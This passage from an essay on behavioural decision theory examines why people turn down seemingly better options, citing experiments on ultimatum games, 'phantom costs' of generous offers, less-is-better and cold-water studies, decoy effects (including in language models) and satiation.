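| Buskens and colleagues | responder only | not the proposer | 6.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | responder only | proposer and experimenter | 59.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | responder only | experimenter | 58.3% |
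| Ma and colleagues | responder only | proposer | 52.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | responder only | nobody | 31.3% |

In the Hefei experiment, either audience alone raised refusals above half, and having both made little further difference. This supports the idea that people refuse out of concern for their reputation. But almost a third of the students refused the money even when nobody could know. Unfairness seems to explain most of these private refusals. On a questionnaire with no money at stake, 36% of the students in the private condition said they would refuse an 8–2 offer, and only 8% said they would refuse an equal one.

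Ma and colleagues attribute the private refusals to negative emotions, but the results of Buskens and colleagues make anger harder to accept as the explanation. Their responders reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, yet refused far fewer of them. Facial muscle recordings showed that people frowned at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict refusal.

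It is not clear why private refusals were so much rarer in this experiment. The Hefei students each decided about one real offer, while these responders played 24 impunity games and may have tired of giving up points. Some of them may also have doubted that the invented proposers existed, which could have affected their choices. Self-image remains a possible motive for refusing in both experiments, because a responder who refuses in private still knows that she refused.

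### Comparing public and private choices

If people refuse an option to send a signal, they should refuse it less often when they believe nobody can see. An experimenter testing this has to choose carefully which option to hide. In the ultimatum game, the refusal is visible, so she hides it. In the $9 experiment, the exit was already hidden, and exits almost stopped when Dana and colleagues hid the game that people were leaving. Both results show that people care about an audience, but a refusal can inform others only if they can see it.

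A refusal that disappears in private may still carry no information, as when approval is worth 120 and every pupil turns down the course. To show that a refusal is informative, an experimenter would also have to find that people with the trait refuse more often than people without it. Even then, observers may not draw the intended conclusion. In the experiment in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), participants could pay to help someone or to punish someone. They spent more on both when another person was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and observers' preference for helpful partners was stronger than their preference for punishers.

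A responder who refuses an unfair split in public may have the same difficulty, since an observer could think she is fair or merely aggressive. This can be worse if some people can punish more easily than others, as *Both Loved and Feared* proposes, because observers may then learn more about a punisher's strength than about her fairness.

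## Turning down free money: what a generous offer reveals

A pupil who turns down a free course shows her classmates something about herself. A person can also learn something from what others offer her, so an addition that makes an offer look better can be her reason for refusing it.

### The diner and the frog's legs

Luce and Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. In the version in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2001), he orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but steak when it also lists frog's legs, which he doesn't want. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose version has fish instead of chicken, explain that he likes steak best if the cook is good but doubts that a mediocre restaurant can cook it well, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs.

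The diner's choices violate contraction consistency, because he picks steak from the longer menu but chicken when frog's legs are removed. The longer menu gives him evidence about the quality of the dishes on it, which Sen called the "epistemic value of the menu". The violation disappears once the description of each dish includes its quality, because the diner prefers a well-cooked steak to chicken, and chicken to a steak that may be badly cooked.

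An observer who knew nothing about restaurants could still see some order in these choices. Kalai and colleagues count how many rankings it takes to account for a person's choices from every possible menu. The diner's choices take two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Enough rankings can explain any choices, but when there are many options, almost every possible pattern of choice takes nearly as many rankings as there are options, so an explanation that takes only two is informative. The count is a crude guide to how simple a person's reason is, though. The choices of the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake take four rankings if there are 16 slices, and her reason is as simple as the diner's.

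Some people who order the second-cheapest wine on the list follow the same pattern as the cake guest, but they may do so because they think the cheapest wine is undrinkable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of reason by whether we can state what the person cares about without mentioning the menu. We can do this for good wine or a good steak, but not for leaving the last apple. This suggests testing whether praise for the rejected option would change the choice. If a trusted friend says the cheapest wine is excellent, the drinker should order it, but praise for the largest slice gives the polite guest no reason to take it.

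A new option can also give someone a reason to reject the existing ones. In one of Sen's examples, a woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee a few hours after meeting him. He then adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, and she goes home. She could still have had the coffee, but she has learned something about him from the second offer.

### Two dollars to eat a cookie

Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, ran ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. "Phantom costs" is their term for unmentioned drawbacks that would explain why an offer is so generous. These costs may turn out to be real.

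In their first experiment, a research assistant called "Tom" approached 200 people sitting alone on a university campus. He said he had some cookies left over from a meal with friends. He asked some people if they would like one, and offered to pay others $2 to eat one. The researchers excluded 18 people, mostly because they couldn't eat cookies or had misunderstood the offer. Among the rest, 39.4% of those offered no money ate a cookie, compared with 20.5% of those offered $2. Many of those who refused thought something was wrong with the cookies.

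Let A be the cookie, A++ the cookie with $2, and B no cookie. Nobody received both offers, so no individual was observed accepting A and refusing A++. But if the two groups were alike, at least 19 people in 100 would do both. Presumably they would also prefer a cookie they knew to be safe with $2 to the same cookie without it. These preferences don't form a cycle, because when they refused Tom's offer they didn't know whether the cookie was safe.

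However, the offers differed in more than the money. Tom invited one group to have a cookie but offered to pay the other group to eat it, which might sound strange whatever the sum. He could have separated the effect of the money from the effect of being paid to eat by handing people $2 with the cookie and letting them choose whether to eat it.

Three further experiments described similar situations to people online, about 200 in each. Participants rated, from −3 to +3, how much they agreed that they would do what the stranger suggested.

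| Suggestion | Average with no payment | Average with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a stranger's spare ice cream | 0.35 | −0.79 |
| Let a stranger into your apartment building | −0.41 | −2.16 |
| Accept a ride home from a fellow air passenger | −0.58 | −1.69 |

When the stranger offered $100 with the ice cream, the share of participants who mentioned a risk when explaining their answer rose from 46% to 71%. With the door and the ride, they feared robbery and kidnapping. Psychologists already knew that paying people for something they enjoy can make them enjoy it less, but that effect should have made participants lose interest in the ice cream rather than worry about it.

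### Wages above the going rate

Next, Vonasch and colleagues asked people to imagine they were looking for work and had found a job advertisement. They varied the wage and told participants what the job normally paid.

| Job | Normal hourly wage | Willingness began to fall above | Highest wage offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver (US) | $20 | $40 | $250 |
| Construction worker (US) | $15 | $35 | $960 |
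| Cleaner (Iran) | 5,000 toman | 10,000 toman | 100,000 toman |

In all three cases, willingness peaked at around double the normal wage. These peaks are approximate. For example, the truck drivers saw no wage between $40 and $100, so their peak could lie above $40. The rise in their willingness from $20 to $40 could also be due to chance (p = 0.051).

A wage above the most attractive level can still be more attractive than the normal wage. The 505 Iranian participants rated five wages on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.01 at the normal wage, 5.67 at double and 5.25 at five times, and it fell below the normal wage's rating only at twenty times, where it was 4.50. American participants rated a construction job on a scale from −10 to +10. Their average rating fell from 4.09 at $15 an hour to 0.58 at $960, where they still leaned slightly towards taking the job on average.

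Vonasch and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two effects of a higher wage. It makes people more excited about the money, though each extra dollar matters less than the last, and it makes them more suspicious once it passes the normal rate. Participants rated the two feelings separately, and both rose with the wage.

### How higher pay can lower a job's value

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how a worker could reach the same conclusion without making a mistake. Suppose 1,000 employers advertise a day's construction work. Fifty of the sites have an unadvertised danger that the worker would give up $1,000 to avoid. Most employers pay $120 for the day (A), some pay $240 (A+), and a few pay $480 (A++).

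| Pay | Safe sites | Dangerous sites | Chance of danger | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 (A) | 780 | 20 | 2.5% | 120 − 25 = $95 |
| $240 (A+) | 150 | 10 | 6.25% | 240 − 62.50 = $177.50 |
| $480 (A++) | 20 | 20 | 50% | 480 − 500 = −$20 |

The chance of danger in each row is the number of dangerous sites divided by the number of all sites that pay that wage. At $480 it is 20 out of 40, even though only 5% of all sites are dangerous, because very few safe employers pay that much.

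Now let B be a day's work for $90 on a site that she knows is safe. She should choose A ($120) over B, and B over A++ ($480). She would prefer A++ to A if she knew the advertised site was safe too, but she doesn't know that, so there is no cycle, as with the cookie.

A raise makes the job worse when the added chance of danger, multiplied by the cost of the danger, exceeds the added pay. Going from A to A++ raises the chance of danger by 47.5 percentage points, which costs her $475, in return for $360 more in pay. If the danger would cost her only $700, the added risk would cost her $332.50 and she should take the higher wage.

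People can also disagree about how common dangerous sites are. In another experiment, Vonasch and colleagues offered a construction wage of either $15 or $22 and measured how distrustful each participant was. The higher wage clearly raised suspicion among distrustful people but not among trusting ones. The extra money appealed equally to both groups.

### Explaining the generosity

Vonasch and colleagues propose that people infer a hidden drawback when they expect the other party to act out of self-interest, the offer seems to go against that interest, and no other obvious reason explains it. A mother's generous offer to her son doesn't meet the first condition, and a low price from a seller who doesn't know what his painting is worth doesn't meet the last, since his ignorance explains the price.

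If this is right, giving people a reason for the offer should make them more willing to accept it. In one scenario, a woman in a park recommends a path with a nice view. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants' willingness to take the path averaged 1.56 when she offered no money and −0.56 when she offered $20. When she explained the $20 offer by saying she was on a game show and would win if they walked that way, the average rose to 0.70.

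The flight experiment is a stricter test because the explanation for the low price was itself a drawback. Participants imagined booking a one-hour flight in Indonesia, where they knew none of the airlines and expected to pay $200 to $300. Two of the three flights cost $235 and $275. The price of the third varied, and some participants also read that it was cheap because its seats were small and uncomfortable.

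| Third flight | Willingness to take it (−10 to +10) | Perceived danger (−10 to +10) |
|---|---|---|
| $205 | 5.26 | −2.49 |
| $15, no explanation | −1.07 | 3.52 |
| $15, uncomfortable seats | 1.44 | 0.96 |

Learning that the $15 flight had worse seats made people more willing to take it, because the seats were a less frightening reason for the low price. If people had judged the flight only by what they had read about it, the explanation should have put them off, since a worse seat makes a flight less appealing.

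The explanation closed only about 40% of the gap between the $15 flight and the $205 one. This may be reasonable, since small seats are a real drawback and also hardly explain such a low fare. In the construction example, an explanation works by making safe employers more likely to pay the high wage. Suppose the worker learns that an employer will owe a large penalty if the building is late, and that among 1,000 employers in that position, 180 with safe sites and 20 with dangerous ones would pay $480. Her estimate of the chance of danger falls from 50% to 10%, and the job is worth $380 to her. A poor excuse would barely change her estimate, because an employer with a dangerous site could give it just as easily.

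Rachel McCloy, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem 'Too Good to Be True'* (2024), suggests that people may also avoid generous offers because they don't want to be in someone's debt. This could explain some refusals of Tom's $2. It applies less easily to the flight, since few passengers feel they owe an airline anything for a low fare, and uncomfortable seats would not obviously cancel such a debt if they did.

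### When suspicion is misplaced

Tom's cookies were fine, so anyone who refused one out of suspicion was wrong about it. But the suspicion could still have been reasonable, because people on the campus had no way of knowing that Tom's money came from a research project. Whether it was reasonable depends on how often honest people make such offers, compared with people who have something to hide. Vonasch and colleagues think that the habit of looking for a hidden drawback protects people from scams.

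The same habit can mislead people when someone else has already checked the offer. Some research participants infer hidden risks from unusually high payments, even though ethics boards review the studies. The habit can also persist after people check an offer themselves. If the construction worker inspects the site, finds it safe and still refuses the $480, either danger isn't her reason or she isn't responding to the evidence.

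Robots are a harder case because a robot presumably gains nothing by cheating anyone, but its owner may. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for parking in an unfamiliar area. A robot or a man points out a free space and, in half the cases, offers $10 to anyone who parks there. Each participant saw a picture of the man or one of five robots. The robots ranged from Jibo, which barely resembles a person, to Geminoid, an android double of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who was also the man in the study.

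The $10 raised average suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale and reduced acceptance by about 17 percentage points. Lebrun and colleagues estimate that the added suspicion lowered acceptance by 28 points, while the money otherwise raised it by 11. Participants were most suspicious of the man (4.79), then of Geminoid (4.08), and least of the other four robots. The extra suspicion caused by the $10 did not differ detectably among the six, so participants were also warier of the man when he offered only the space. They rated his picture and Geminoid's as the most disturbing. Because the study included only one man, it is hard to say whether participants distrusted humans more than robots or just disliked his photograph.

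Participants often explained a robot's free offer by its programming or a malfunction. When the robot also offered $10, they more often mentioned intentions, and some imagined a person controlling it remotely. If they meant that the robot itself was plotting something, they seem to have carried over a habit from dealing with people. Suspecting whoever was behind the robot is more reasonable. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents When They Make Unreasonably Generous Offers* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), a human or robot salesperson offered a car at about 5% or 85% off, and participants suspected both the salesperson and the salesperson's manager of ulterior motives.

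### Imagined offers and real ones

Of Vonasch and colleagues' ten experiments, only the cookie experiment presented people with a real offer. The others used vignettes, short descriptions of a situation followed by questions about what the reader would do. Someone answering a survey loses nothing by turning down $250 an hour, but a person behind on her rent might accept the job despite the risk. Vonasch and colleagues suggest that desperate people may overlook hidden costs, which is why scammers target them. A real applicant could also call the employer to ask about the job.

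Another problem with vignettes is that readers may treat an odd detail as a clue. If a stranger in a story offers $100 for opening a door, a reader may reasonably suspect that the writer put the money there for a reason. Her refusal would then depend partly on that suspicion.

Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, had a human or a small humanoid robot called Nao offer people a cookie, with or without $2, either in person or through pictures online. The $2 made people more suspicious in both settings, whether the human or the robot made the offer. People accepted the human's offer more often in person than online, but the setting made no clear difference for the robot. Online studies may therefore exaggerate how often people refuse a human's offer, even if they correctly show that adding money arouses suspicion.

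The script was also strange, because the robot claimed to have been eating cookies with friends. The same three researchers corrected this in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (human–robot interaction), and found that people were less suspicious when the explanation was believable.

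## Paying less for the larger dinner set: contrast and context effects

The people who refused Tom's $2 cookie suspected a hidden drawback. Shoppers may also pay less for a larger bundle, even when the seller lists everything in it, because they have nothing to compare it with.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a shop where dinner sets usually cost between $30 and $60. The smaller set (A) had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set (A++) had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set, along with nine broken ones. Some students saw only one set and others saw both, and all named the most they would pay.

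| Average price | A: 24 pieces, all intact | A++: 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Suppose a shopper values the sets at these averages, each set costs $28, and B stands for keeping her money. If she sees only the smaller set, she buys it (A over B). If she sees only the larger set, she keeps her money (B over A++). If she sees both, she prefers the larger one (A++ over A). This is the canteen customer's cycle, but it depends on showing her the sets separately. When she sees both, she values each at more than $28, so she no longer prefers B to A++. No student could show the whole pattern, because each saw either one set or both.

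Doubt about the intact pieces can't be the main reason students offered less for the larger set when they saw it alone. The broken saucers might have raised such doubt, much as frog's legs on a menu reassure a diner about the steak, but students who saw both sets read about the same broken saucers and still offered more for the larger one.

The finding that people will pay less for the larger set seems stable. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference abstract, reports a repeat of three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. Among people who saw only one dinner set, the smaller set's advantage was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. There was weaker support for the less surprising result that people who see both options prefer the one with more.

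### Judging one thing at a time

In separate evaluation, people judge an option in isolation, while in joint evaluation they compare several options presented together. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) argue in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that practically all judgements use one of these modes or a mixture of the two.

Hsee explains the dinner set result by arguing that people judging one thing alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. Few students know whether 31 pieces of crockery is a lot, but anyone can see that 31 intact pieces out of 40 is a poor proportion and that 24 out of 24 is a perfect one. When people see both sets, the number of usable pieces becomes easy to judge too, because they can compare the two.

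Hsee found the same reversal with ice cream, using 69 students. One seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only the larger serving would pay $1.66 for it, and those who saw only the smaller would pay $2.26. Students who saw both would pay $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. Hsee expects people in the ice-cream business to be less prone to this reversal, since they know what 7 ounces is worth without looking at the cup. If he is right, buyers pay more for less because they don't know what the ice cream is worth, and they would be unlikely to accept that as a reason for doing so.

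Some reversals involve a real trade-off. An earlier study by Hsee used two applicants for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. When people saw only one of the applicants, they would pay more for the one with better grades. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated the study and found a clear difference between the applicants when people evaluated them separately, but no detectable difference when people evaluated them together. An employer could reasonably favour either applicant, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to favour 7 ounces of ice cream over 8.

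List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, tested the effect on people bidding for baseball cards. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, says the larger package held ten valuable cards and three less valuable ones. WonderHowTo, which puts the number of good cards at seven, describes three groups of bidders. Those who saw both packages bid more for the larger, but those who saw only the smaller package bid more than those who saw only the larger. This makes it harder to attribute Hsee's result to students answering carelessly about an imaginary sale. The extra cards are also easier to count as an improvement than broken saucers, since even a mediocre card is worth something.

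### The longer cold-water trial

People can also prefer the worse of two options after trying both. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water on two occasions. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful, though still unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first.

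The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. If pain is all that matters, the short trial is strictly better, because the long one includes the same pain and then adds more. Yet 22 of the 32 students chose the long trial. In a second version of the experiment, students did not use a dial to report their discomfort from moment to moment, and 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

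Kahneman and colleagues explain this with their earlier finding that people's memory of an unpleasant episode depends mostly on its worst and last moments, and very little on how long it lasted. In one of those earlier studies, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than 2, 5, 8. The longer series contains more discomfort (19 against 15), but the average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 against 8).

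The choices in the cold-water experiment fit this account. Seventeen of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale at the end of the long trial chose to repeat that trial, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

Someone might knowingly accept 30 seconds of mild pain to have a better memory of the whole episode. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that their students were doing this, since none mentioned any advantage of the extra pain. On average, the students also wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst moment, although most knew that it hadn't been shorter. The researchers call the choice a mistake and believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it. They didn't test this, but it seems very likely.

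Unlike the students who saw one dinner set, these students knew about both options when they chose. But they were comparing two memories, and nobody had told them that the long trial contained the short one. Comparing options helps people avoid a dominated one only if the comparison lets them see that it is dominated.

### When contrast is a reason

A person might also turn down something superb because ordinary things would disappoint her afterwards. Suppose a woman drinks a glass of ordinary wine every evening. The ordinary wine (A) is worth 10 to her, a beer (B) is worth 8, and a glass of a friend's superb wine (A++) would be worth 50. She expects that after tasting the superb wine, she would enjoy each of her next 30 glasses of ordinary wine 2 points less. She would then lose 60 points of later enjoyment, so the superb glass would be worth −10 overall. If the friend has only the superb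 wine and beer, she should take the beer.

Whether she should refuse depends on how large the contrast is and how long it lasts. If it wore off after ten evenings, the superb glass would reduce her later enjoyment by only 20 points and be worth 30 overall, so she should drink it. She should also drink it if she is about to give up wine, because she would have no later glasses to spoil.

Comparisons can make good things less satisfying. Hsee cites a 1995 study by Victoria Medvec, Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich, who found that bronze medallists were generally happier with their results than silver medallists. Silver medallists thought about the gold they had nearly won, while bronze medallists thought about how close they had come to winning no medal. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes experiments in which products better than average for their kind seemed less attractive when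 people judged them side by side.

But the medallists and the people comparing products had the better alternative in mind. A woman drinking ordinary wine three weeks after refusing a superb bottle may not be thinking about that bottle, and she may not have foreseen this when she refused it. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people often predict their feelings while comparing several options but then live with only one, which can make them exaggerate how much the difference between the options will matter.

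Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's catalogue of replications classes the results as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. People who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 predicted a larger difference in happiness than appeared among people who considered only one of these outcomes. People did not overpredict the difference between outcomes that differed in kind.

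The woman has both wines in mind when she decides, and people are liable to exaggerate differences when they compare options side by side. If the true loss is 1 point per glass, the superb wine takes away 30 points, is worth 20 overall, and beats the beer. However, the two wines differ more in kind than in amount, and the replication found no exaggeration for differences in kind. The experiments also used imagined outcomes and did not measure how a superb experience affects later ones. Her reason is therefore coherent, but she should be less confident in it than most people are in their own forecasts.

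### Decoys and compromises

In the dinner-set study, the second option helped people see what they were getting. Adding a third option can also change how people choose between the first two, even if hardly anyone wants the third. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats, A and B, with the same rent, and the letting agent shows her another.

| Flat | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 m² | 40 minutes |
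| B | 45 m² | 20 minutes |
| A− | 55 m² | 45 minutes |
| C | 75 m² | 60 minutes |

A− is smaller than A and further away, so A dominates it. B does not, because A− is larger than B. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option like A− makes people more likely to choose A. This is the attraction effect, and A− is the decoy. If the agent adds C instead, A becomes the middle option on both size and commute, and more people choose it. This is the compromise effect, which does not require a dominated option.

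Someone who chooses B over A, but chooses A once A− is also available, violates contraction consistency. A group can also violate a weaker rule called regularity, which says that adding an option can reduce the share of people who choose an existing option but can't increase it.

If a tester puts A, A++ and B on one menu, A is a decoy for A++. The attraction effect should then push people towards A++, so someone who refuses A++ when the only alternative is B may take it when A is also there. Testing options in pairs could therefore reveal refusals that would not appear with a menu of three.

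### What an extra option can tell a chooser

A chooser who finds size and commuting time hard to weigh against each other may learn something about flat A from the decoy A−. This possibility challenges the usual view that decoys cause errors, which rests on the fact that A− does not make A larger or nearer.

Suppose she has no idea whether A or B is better for her, and thinks of all three flats as independent draws from the same market. There are six equally likely orders of merit. She can see that A beats A−, which leaves three of them, from best to worst:

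- A, B, A−
- A, A−, B
- B, A, A−

A beats B in two of the three, so the chance that A is better has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Andrew Howes and colleagues developed a fuller argument of this kind in 2016. In their theory, a person estimates the value of each option with some error, and also notices which options are better than others on each attribute. Using both kinds of evidence improves her choices on average and also produces decoy effects.

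The calculation fails if someone designed the decoy to be a worse version of A. A would then beat A− however good or bad A was, so she would learn nothing about A from the comparison, and the chance would go back to 1/2. Experimenters make their decoys this way, and presumably some sellers do too. A person who responds to such a decoy may be following a sensible rule where it doesn't apply.

Birger Wernerfelt in 1995 and Emir Kamenica in 2008 proposed that buyers learn from what shops stock. Suppose a hiker knows that she carries about as much as most people but doesn't know how many litres that is. If a shop sells rucksacks of 30, 45 and 60 litres, the 45-litre one is a sensible guess, because shops tend to stock what their customers need. If the shop sold 15, 30 and 45 litres instead, the sensible guess would be 30. This reasoning justifies the compromise effect, in which buyers favour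 the middle option. It also predicts that her choice should stop depending on the range if she knows how many litres she needs or learns that the shop chose its stock at random.

Buyers can also draw the opposite lesson from a dominated option. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (2006) describes a consumer who sees two products at the same price and infers that the one with better visible features is probably worse in some way she can't see. Seeing A− at the same rent as flat A would make her warier of A rather than more attracted to it. So the information account predicts a decoy effect only if we add an assumption about what the chooser believes about the market.

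### Decoys with realistic options

Both explanations assume that decoys change choices, but the effect depends heavily on how researchers present the options. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) lists 2014 papers by Frederick and colleagues and by Yang and Lynn among the work that raised doubts about how widely the effect applies. According to Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, some researchers find no attraction effect in realistic purchases, for example when they show pictures of the products, or when the two main options are not equally valuable.

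The original researchers replied that the effect requires a person to be nearly indifferent between the two main options, give their attributes about equal importance, and easily notice that one option dominates the decoy. The decoy also mustn't be too unattractive. These conditions are plausible, but they narrow the claim considerably. A table of square metres and minutes makes dominance obvious, but someone walking through three flats would have to notice it for herself, and she may care more about the light in the kitchen than about either number.

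They also limit how much a decoy can explain. If a person clearly prefers A++ to B, a decoy near B should seldom change her mind.

### Decoys in language models

A language model that chooses between products usually reads them as text and numbers, the format in which people show the effect most readily. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they acted as recruiters, and how strong the effects were depended on the decoy's qualifications. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found attraction and compromise effects in all of the several GPT models they tested. They also found a repulsion effect, in which a decoy drives choices away from the option it resembles.

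*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the closest comparison with people, had a different result. It tested 501 people and their "digital twins", copies of a language model that each receive one person's earlier answers to over 500 questions. Each person and twin made three imaginary purchases: one from a pair of products, one from a pair plus a dominated decoy, and one from a pair plus an extreme option. The researchers wrote new descriptions of the products, which were printers, televisions and phone plans, so that the model could not have seen them in training.

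The dominated decoy made people more likely to choose the option it was meant to help (p = 0.01), but had no detectable effect on the twins. The extreme option had no detectable effect on people as a whole, and it made the twins less likely to choose the middle option. But the twins already chose the favoured options much more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to raise that rate. People who spent longer on their decisions showed a compromise effect, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the effect.

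*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, such as a bank customer's message, and gives a probability to each label on a list. To test whether irrelevant options affect these probabilities, the researchers started with the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third label. They varied the order of the labels and repeated the calls to separate real shifts from random variation.

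Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted them by about a quarter in one direction or the other. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it and raised the odds of the correct answer by about 10%, whereas an attraction effect would have raised the odds of the wrong answer. But these labels differ from flats or televisions, because one is correct and the added label is not a worse version of the one it resembles. The experiment shows that this model's probabilities depend on the list, and is weak evidence about how a model would choose between goods.

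Rajput and colleagues could remove the dependence almost entirely by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Separate evaluation had a similar drawback for Hsee's students. The price they gave for one dinner set couldn't depend on the other set, but they also missed what a comparison would have shown them.

The wording around a choice can matter as much as the options themselves. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model tested was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt included a cue associated with pleasure rather than a practical one. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one more than tripled the rate of premium choices, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. Wanting a treat is a good reason to buy the premium product,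 but the source of the money is a much weaker one, unless the buyer can spend the gift card only on luxuries.

### With both options in view

Most people who see both dinner sets or both packages of cards seem to reject the judgement that people make when they see only one. They offer more for the larger bundle because it contains extra items, such as the cups in the larger dinner set. The evidence comes from different groups, so it doesn't show anyone changing her mind, but a buyer who had offered $23 for the larger set could hardly defend that price after seeing the smaller one at $33.

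Joint evaluation isn't always the better guide, though. Hsee describes a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. The critic reads both, but the public will read only one, and might have enjoyed the version the critic rejected. The same could be true of the heaped ice cream, if a full cup gives more pleasure to someone who never sees the larger serving. The buyer may then endorse paying for that pleasure, as long as she doesn't believe she is getting more ice cream.

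The cold-water students chose the longer trial after trying both, but they misremembered how much each had hurt. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. They expect most patients to refuse if asked beforehand, but to prefer the longer procedure after experiencing both. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) treats this as a moral problem for doctors. A patient who knows that the longer procedure contains all the pain of the shorter one, and still wants it because it will leave a better memory, has a reason that the students lacked.

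With decoys, people see every option from the start, so showing them the full menu can't settle whether they endorse their choice. Telling them where the extra option came from would be more useful. The hiker can stand by her 45-litre rucksack if the shop's range reflects what hikers buy, but the flat-hunter has no reason to prefer A once she learns that the agent invented A− to sell A. The wine drinker also sees both options when she refuses the superb bottle, but evidence about how much she would enjoy her ordinary wine over the following month might change her mind.

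## Declining another snack: satiation and moderation

The wine drinker refuses a superb glass because it would make her later glasses of ordinary wine less enjoyable. More often, people decline something extra because they have already had enough.

### When more is worse

Suppose eating x pancakes is worth 10x − x² to someone. Each of the first five pancakes adds less than the one before, and each one after that makes her worse off.

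| Pancakes eaten | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 4 (A) | 24 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 24 |
| 8 (A++) | 16 |

Let B be a bowl of fruit worth 20 to her. She chooses four pancakes (A) over the fruit, and the fruit over eight pancakes (A++). These choices would form a cycle only if she also preferred eight pancakes to four, but eight are worth less to her, so her ranking is A, B, A++. The larger plate has more of what she likes about the smaller one, but it isn't the better option for her.

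Satiation also predicts that she will prefer the pancakes to the fruit when there are three to seven pancakes, and the fruit when there are fewer or more. It could not explain her accepting four pancakes, refusing five and accepting six, because if their value rises to a single peak and then falls, the amounts she accepts must form an unbroken range.

Diminishing returns alone would not justify choosing four pancakes over eight. If each pancake added less value than the last but always added some, eight would still be better.

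### Leaving the surplus

These values assume that she eats everything on the plate. If she can leave three of the eight pancakes, the larger plate is worth 25 to her, and she should choose it over the fruit and even over the plate of four. Economists call the ability to discard a surplus without penalty free disposal. When it applies, satiation is no reason to reject the larger amount, because anyone who has it can reduce it to the smaller one.

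Disposal often has a downside, though. Suppose leftovers offend the cook, and each uneaten pancake lowers the plate's value to the diner by 1. She does best by leaving two or three, which makes the plate worth 22, so she should still take it. If each uneaten pancake lowers the value by 3, the plate is worth at most 18 and she should take the fruit. Her best choice switches at a penalty of 2 per pancake.

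Sometimes a person can't get rid of the surplus, as when she has already stirred too much sugar into her coffee. Someone who expects to eat whatever is in front of her can't freely dispose of the surplus either, but her problem is self-control. Money is usually easy to save or give away, so someone who turns down a larger sum probably has another reason, such as suspicion or worry about what others will think.

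If a question gives only a choice between "eight pancakes" and "four pancakes", it's unclear whether the chooser must eat them all. Two people with the same appetite could answer differently because they made different assumptions about leftovers.

### Stopping the search

People also pass up better options because finding them takes effort. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some standard but may not be the best. Tyson (2005) explains in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* that Simon thought people's information and ability to calculate were too limited for them to make optimal decisions.

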